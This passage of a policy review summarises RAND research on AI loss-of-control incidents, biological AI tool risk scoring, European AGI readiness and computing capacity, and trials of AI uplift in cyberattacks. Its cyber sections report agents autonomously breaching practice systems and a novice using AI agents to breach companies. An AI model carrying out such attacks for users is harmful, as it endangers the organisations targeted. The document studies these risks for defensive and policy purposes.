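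Containment has received the least attention. In May, Gruetzemacher (2026) found in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that existing work still focused almost entirely on alignment and prevention. Gruetzemacher separates incidents in which people could regain control at extreme cost from those in which they could not regain it at all. The RAND report's containment measures would be most useful in the first kind. For the second, people have to limit what an AI could attack before an incident begins.

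RAND Europe and AISI are designing a framework for monitoring AI in critical infrastructure, which deals with more ordinary dependence on the technology. RAND Europe listed the project as under way in the summer of 2026, without saying which unit is responsible, and does not appear to have published the framework or any findings. If operators regularly reported the same indicators, a government would at least have a record of real dependencies and failures, which no exercise can provide. That record would also partly provide the baseline that the FlowGPT participants lacked, although reliance on AI is not the same as exposure to AI-enabled attack.

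### Scoring biological tools

The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools covers existing software that helps scientists design and predict biological molecules and systems. Most of these tools have legitimate uses in medicine. The index is meant to help governments, funders and developers decide which tools to examine more closely because somebody could misuse them. RAND developed it with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

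Credit for the index is also shared within RAND. In the newsletter announcing CAST, RAND presented the index as work by the centre's predecessors. The Frontiers of Technology Hub lists it among its own projects, and Zakaria, a co-author, has presented it under the RAND Europe name. It is unclear from these sources which unit led it.

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes a six-step method. The researchers defined eight categories of tool, searched for examples, shortlisted those at the frontier, surveyed the field as a whole, assessed each shortlisted tool and combined the results into a composite score. They judged each shortlisted tool on its capabilities relevant to misuse, its maturity and how easily people can obtain it. Two tools with similar capabilities may therefore rank differently if one is easier to obtain.

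The team found more than 1,100 tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 in detail. It rated 13 of them (23%) red, meaning action to reduce risk was a high priority, and 15 (26%) amber, meaning they should be reviewed case by case. The other 29 (51%) needed no immediate action. Many of the highest-risk tools were fully open source, which helps both honest researchers and malicious users.

The team deliberately chose the most advanced biological AI tools, so its findings do not mean that a quarter of all such tools are dangerous. The ratings also depend on expert judgement about which capabilities matter and how much weight to give availability, and another panel could reasonably rate the tools differently. A red rating does not mean that anyone has shown that a person could cause harm with the tool. Zakaria presents the index as a way to choose tools for deeper assessment, and it suits that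 purpose well because no government could test a thousand tools thoroughly.

Its larger weakness is that a fixed list soon becomes incomplete, since most of the 57 tools had appeared within the 18 months before the research. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* acknowledges that existing assessments are "mostly static and descriptive" and describes a successor, still in development, that RAND intends to update continuously. Software would find new tools and make a first assessment, and experts would review the ones that seemed important. The public would see summaries, while trusted governments would see the details. A calculator would let developers rate their own tools, though RAND stresses that the result would not be a safety certificate.

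### Europe and artificial general intelligence

In December 2025, RAND Europe published *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a scenario study of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive, how it would change relations between states and whether Europe was ready. The study defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. Its RAND authors gave their affiliation as CAST rather than RAND Europe, and wrote it with the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, and academics from several universities.

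The researchers concluded that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. They reached this window by reading other people's forecasts, which differ widely:

| Forecast | Earlier date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | about 25% by the early 2030s | 50% by the 2040s |
| Metaculus, a prediction site, late 2024 | about 25% by 2027 | 50% by 2031 |
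| Mathematical models, combined by the research institute Epoch AI in 2023 | about 8% by 2030 | about 27% by 2050 |
| Individual and group judgements, combined by Epoch AI in 2023 | about 25% by 2030 | about 57% by 2050 |

The forecasts are not strictly comparable. Metaculus's definition includes robotics, for example, while Epoch AI's reviews concern AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution. In the combined models, AGI becomes more likely than not in the 2080s, some 40 years later than in the combined judgements. The 2030–2040 window reflects the view that the newer and more bullish forecasts deserve more weight, rather than a formula applied to these numbers.

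They supported that view by asking whether anything was likely to stop progress. The computing power used to train leading models had grown about fivefold a year, and better algorithms had halved the computing power needed for a given result every eight months. Together, these amount to a roughly fifteenfold annual increase in effective computing power. The researchers looked for shortages of data, chips, electricity or money that would end this growth soon, and found reasons why it might slow but no clear barrier. This is a fair argument for planning for the possibility of early AGI, which is all they claimed, but it would not support a particular date.

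Negele and colleagues assessed Europe using firmer, though still imperfect, numbers. European models trailed the American and Chinese leaders by 6 to 12 months. On one broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the best model from the French company Mistral scored 75.3%, compared with 85.1% for DeepSeek's and 88% for Anthropic's. The EU had nearly 5% of the world's AI computing power, while the US had about 75% and China 14%. The computing figures came from a dataset that covered only 10–20% of AI supercomputers and overrepresented government machines, as they noted in a footnote.

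Europe also had less capacity to follow developments in AI. The EU AI Office had a budget of €46 million, while AISI had £100 million, according to the notice for RAND's January 2026 webinar *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*. Germany had no AI safety institute. Officials in the FlowGPT exercises pointed to the same shortage when they asked for independent technical capacity.

The review drew on about 300 sources and ended in November 2025. It covered only publications in English, so it may have missed some national debates and plans in Europe. Newer models have since replaced all those in the comparison, so the lag of 6 to 12 months is a 2025 measurement and should not be quoted as the current gap. The Centre for Future Generations still uses the 5% figure in its policy proposals, usually without the footnote's warning.

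### Pooling Europe's chips

*Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a later report, gives newer figures on computing and suggests how Europe could make better use of the capacity it has. It examines distributed training, in which data centres far apart work together to train one model. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, so developers have usually put them on a single site, but techniques for spreading them out have improved quickly since 2023. The hub lists the July 2026 report among its publications, but the report's summary does not state which unit produced it.

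The researchers reviewed the literature, consulted experts and estimated how much computing and electrical power Europe would need. They expressed computing capacity in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip:

| | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | about 123,000 | about 1.4 million |
| 2030 | about 3.2 million | at least 19.4 million |

The central European estimate for 2030 assumes that all confirmed and likely projects get built. Capacity would then grow 26-fold in about four years, which leaves little room for the delays in permits and grid connections that the report describes. Europe would go from about an eleventh of American capacity to about a sixth. The gap would still widen from 1.3 million chips to more than 16 million, and the American figure is a minimum.

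Distributed training could combine clusters that are each too small for frontier work, though it adds no chips. It would help more with electricity than with chips, because utilities are more willing to supply several modest sites than one very large one, and the sites can wait in connection queues in different countries at the same time. It could also ease political disputes by giving more countries a share of the data centres. The researchers recommended surveying spare grid capacity and fibre connections, and simplifying cross-border rules.

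Pooling all 3.2 million would require their owners to stop using them for anything else, so the total is an upper limit on what Europe could devote to a single model. The researchers also named lack of capital as the main cause of Europe's lag, but set it aside to study a narrower problem. They argue that distributed training would remove some obstacles if Europe had already decided to pay for a frontier model.

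### Whether the EU acted

Negele and colleagues recommended that the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, commission an "AGI Preparedness Report", rather than proposing a detailed programme for the EU themselves. The report would be modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. A politically prominent and technically credible author would lead a small expert team free to reach its own conclusions. The author would answer three questions, ideally within six months: how Europe could benefit from AGI while remaining sovereign, how it could prepare its institutions and societies, and how it could strengthen international stability.

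The Commission does not seem to have ordered such a report. The nearest equivalent is a blueprint that Jim Hagemann Snabe, its special envoy for industrial AI, delivered to von der Leyen on 30 November 2026. Snabe had been due to submit a conventional report in March 2027 but decided that AI was moving too fast to wait, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026). The blueprint gives Europe 12 to 18 months to gain momentum. It calls for a European chip design house and European AI models for research and cyber security. It also calls for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

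A well-known figure therefore reported quickly to the Commission president, much as the RAND study had suggested, but on a narrower subject. The blueprint is non-binding and mainly about getting industry to adopt AI, as The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) notes. It bears on the first of the three questions much more than on the other two. Von der Leyen touched on the third in September. Soares and Jahangir (2026) reported in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech* that she planned to bring the leading American AI companies together to discuss the risks of advanced models. She also said that Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology itself to gain the most from it, a view that makes a pooled European training run less of a priority.

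*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which outside experts wrote between May and September, came closer to what Negele and colleagues proposed. It covers economic strength, protection from AI-enabled shocks and public institutions. Its senior council includes the former Commission vice-president Margrethe Vestager and Michiel Bakker, a co-author of the RAND Europe study. But no EU institution commissioned it, so it lacks the official mandate that was central to the proposal.

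According to B.T., Snabe's blueprint also calls for Europe's share of the world's computing power to rise from under 5% to 15% by 2030. Unless B.T. and the distributed training report measure computing power very differently, Europe would miss that target even if it built everything now confirmed or likely. The report estimates that Europe would then have 3.2 million chips, at most 14% of the European and American total combined, and a smaller share once China and other countries are counted.

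## A controlled trial and a later test of AI in cyberattacks

The organisers of the FlowGPT exercises assumed that criminals could do serious damage with a frontier model. AISI commissioned RAND to test how much such a model helps an attacker. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of uplift, which is how much having AI improves people's performance at a task. The trial found limited evidence of uplift. Four weeks after RAND published it, four of its ten authors published a second report, in which newer AI solved all the challenges from the trial almost unaided.

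RAND does not state which unit conducted either study, and the authors' posts do not settle the question. Jair Aguirre, the trial's first author, is a senior information scientist and a professor at RAND's graduate school, according to a RAND profile that does not name an office. Benjamin Sperisen, first author of the second report, is a senior economist at RAND, according to Sperisen's website. Henri Van Soest, the trial's second author, works in RAND Europe's defence group, according to an OECD profile. Evie Graham also co-wrote a RAND Europe study of new weapons, *Novel effectors* (Dee, Eken and colleagues), but that is weak evidence of where Graham works. Neither Zakaria nor Gunashekar is an author of either report, although RAND Europe lists the second one among the Frontiers of Technology Hub's publications. Both studies are best credited to RAND, with a RAND Europe defence researcher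 in a senior role.

### How the trial worked

Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted "capture the flag" challenges, in which players try to break into a deliberately vulnerable practice computer system. The challenges included three attack chains that each ran from the first step of an attack to the last. The researchers wanted to study attackers below expert level, so they compared novices with a more technical group that included people with some background in cyber security.

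The researchers randomly chose half the participants to have access to AI, and the rest worked without it. If participants had chosen for themselves, the most determined might have picked AI, and the researchers could not have separated the tool's effect from that of determination. Random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly between the groups, including differences nobody thought to measure.

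The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots, asking them questions but doing the work themselves.

This was a fairly large trial for the field. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 experts about 16 studies of this kind. The studies had a median of 110 participants.

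### What the researchers found

Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the participants with AI did better, and novices seemed to gain more than technical participants:

| Difference between participants with and without AI | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of the easiest chain | 18 percentage points higher | 5 percentage points higher |
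| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

A percentage point is the unit for the difference between two percentages. A rise from 30% to 48% is 18 percentage points, or a 60% increase in the number of people who succeed.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave beginners some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue, but helped them less later. Part of that motivation may have come from knowing they had AI, since researchers can't hide from participants whether they have a chatbot. Paskov and colleagues treat the effect of such expectations as error if the aim is to measure the model, but as part of the result if the aim is to measure realistic use. The second approach seems better for this trial, because a real attacker would also know they had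 AI.

Half the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The researchers concluded that refusals made participants less efficient. But they did not assign refusals at random, and people who asked more pointed questions probably met more of them, so the trial does not provide a reliable estimate of how much protection the models' safeguards offer.

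The speed ratios are also weaker evidence than the completion rates because they cover only people who finished. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but it doesn't ensure that the finishers are. If AI helped some weaker novices finish who would otherwise have given up, the finishers with AI would be less able on average than those without it, and the ratio would understate the benefit.

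A larger comparison suggests the opposite about who gains most from AI. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a hacking contest run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained a good deal from AI, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. The company apparently did not assign AI at random, so the teams may have differed in other ways. The contest is still a reminder that AI can make people worse at a task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

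### Why an insignificant result does not mean no effect

The differences in completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large (by convention, usually less than one time in 20). Random assignment evens out the groups only on average. In any single trial, the AI group may by luck get a few extra capable people, and luck matters more when the groups are small.

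Suppose, for illustration, that each group had 40 novices, and that 12 of them finished the easiest chain without AI and 19 with it, a gap of about 18 percentage points. If AI made no difference, luck would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about one time in ten. The true effect could plausibly be anything from slight harm to an improvement of nearly 40 points. The result would fit an effect of zero about as well as an effect twice the size of the one observed. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real effect of 18 points, the researchers would need roughly 120 novices in each group, more than the whole trial had.

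The best estimate from the trial is that chatbots helped novices quite a lot on the easiest chain. There is too little data to rule out chance, but the trial does not show that chatbots were useless to novices on that chain.

The harder chains are more informative. Nearly everyone with AI failed to complete them, so the researchers could hardly have missed a large effect on completion, at least for these people, with these models, in the time allowed. But they could have missed a small one. If AI raised the success rate from zero to 2%, a group of about 78 people would produce one or two successes, which would be easy to dismiss. The same rate among thousands of would-be criminals would matter to a police force.

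*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial from the same period with 153 participants, tested whether chatbots helped novices with laboratory work. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the full set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about three times in four. The cyber trial's result on the easiest chain hints at a benefit from AI, but the biology trial's main result does not.

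### The second test

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool in which a Claude model can write programs, run them and act on the results. With the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than US$20 in fees. Human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers put no meaningful cyber knowledge in their prompts and intervened only when a process hung.

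The two results are compatible because the trial measured how well people worked with AI, while the later test measured how well AI worked with hardly any human help. In the trial, a chatbot could suggest a next step, but the participant had to understand it, carry it out, recognise whether it had worked and decide whether to go on. A beginner can fail at any of those points even if the advice is good. An agent does all of them itself and doesn't give up out of discouragement.

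The models were also newer, so the researchers can't say how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from letting a model act. They could find out by running the older models as agents, or by giving novices the newer ones as chatbots. The answer may not matter much to a company deciding how to defend itself, because attackers can get both improvements together. It matters more to an AI developer deciding whether to restrict a model or the tools around it.

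The second test had no control group of comparable attempts without AI. That would normally be a serious flaw, but the trial provides a rough substitute, because nearly everyone who tried the harder chains without AI failed. Luck can't explain the gap between almost no successes without AI in the trial and success on every challenge in the second test.

The test included no novices. The researchers operated Claude Code themselves and knew that each challenge had a solution. They inferred that anyone able to install the tool could now do the same, and that unskilled people can probably exploit many unpatched systems, now or very soon. The inference is reasonable given how little guidance they supplied, and a case from the same month supports it. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reported that an inexperienced attacker had used AI agents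 to breach 14 companies, though the attacker's work had some serious flaws. This case shows that such attacks are possible, but we don't know from it how many other beginners tried and failed.

Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had made on the same target, which saved time and money. They warn that real attackers' agents could exploit partly repaired systems in the same way. Because that attempt did not start from a clean system, its time and cost would make the model look more capable than it was.

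Nobody was defending the practice systems, which is the largest difference between the test and a real attack. A company's security staff may notice an intruder and cut off access, and they may have their own AI. Sperisen and colleagues say that future evaluations need active defenders, but acknowledge that such tests are harder and more expensive to build and that the results will depend on how good the defenders are.

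Practice challenges also contain a deliberately planted way in. That limitation became less reassuring in December, when Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that, by AISI's account, two OpenAI models had compromised a hardened simulated company network with no planted way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

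### A trial that was out of date when it appeared

Participants in the trial used frontier models from August 2025 or earlier, and RAND published the results on 28 May 2026. AISI tracks progress by the length of the cyber security tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, it would have roughly quadrupled between August 2025 and the end of May 2026. Newer models soon exceeded that estimate.

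The delay is hard to avoid because researchers have to recruit and supervise participants, analyse the results and put the report through review. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that researchers cannot simply repeat a trial when a new model comes out, because they would need new participants. A developer may also change a model during a long trial. Another expert, who was working on a cyber security study, said that the same model had begun to refuse more requests than before. RAND's trial ran for up to five months, long enough for such a change to be a risk.

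RAND handled the problem well by testing the new agents on the old challenges and publishing quickly. Someone who read only the trial in June 2026 would have concluded that novices struggle even with AI, which was probably accurate for 2025 but misleading by then.

Researchers can also keep an old trial useful by reexamining its records. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the transcripts of the biology trial for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND. They found that the 2025 models had often given novices wrong advice and that models from 2026 were more accurate. If RAND kept the conversations from the cyber trial, it could check whether participants were held back by bad advice or by difficulty using good advice. This would cost far less than a new trial, though it wouldn't show what a novice would have done with better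 answers.

Human trials are still useful even though agents can now do so much alone. Only a trial with people can show whether beginners persist, are put off by a refusal, or can direct an agent when it goes wrong. Agent tests are cheap enough to run on every new model, and researchers could use them to decide when another human trial is worth the money.

### Recommendations and AISI's response

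Aguirre and colleagues made seven recommendations:

- AI developers should avoid enabling new would-be attackers, while continuing to develop advanced cyber capabilities.
- Companies' security teams should keep patching known weaknesses and prepare for attackers who persist longer.
- People who measure uplift should concentrate on bottleneck tasks, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.
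- Researchers should agree on standard benchmarks and build tools to collect the data.
- Evaluators should make studies of people working with AI a standard part of cyber security assessments.
- Regulators should require developers to report the uplift their models may provide.
- Developers and threat analysts should build a widely accessible database that links misuse of AI to malicious activity.

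The first two follow from the onboarding result, since the trial's main sign of danger was that AI might keep beginners from giving up. The advice on patching has become stronger since the second test. The reporting requirement needs more detail than the trial alone would suggest. A developer that tested its model only as a chatbot could truthfully report little uplift and then sell an agent built on the same model, so a regulator would have to specify which product the developer must test and with which tools. The database would record how often attackers succeed with AI outside a practice system, which neither study can measure.

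AISI does not appear to have published an account of how it used the trial. Its own tests are more like the second study. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 against two simulated networks, one requiring 32 steps and the other seven. Performance rose by a similar amount each time researchers multiplied the computing power a model could use on an attempt, with no sign of a plateau. The runs in RAND's second test cost less than US$20 altogether, so an attacker willing to spend more might succeed against harder targets than the challenges in that test.
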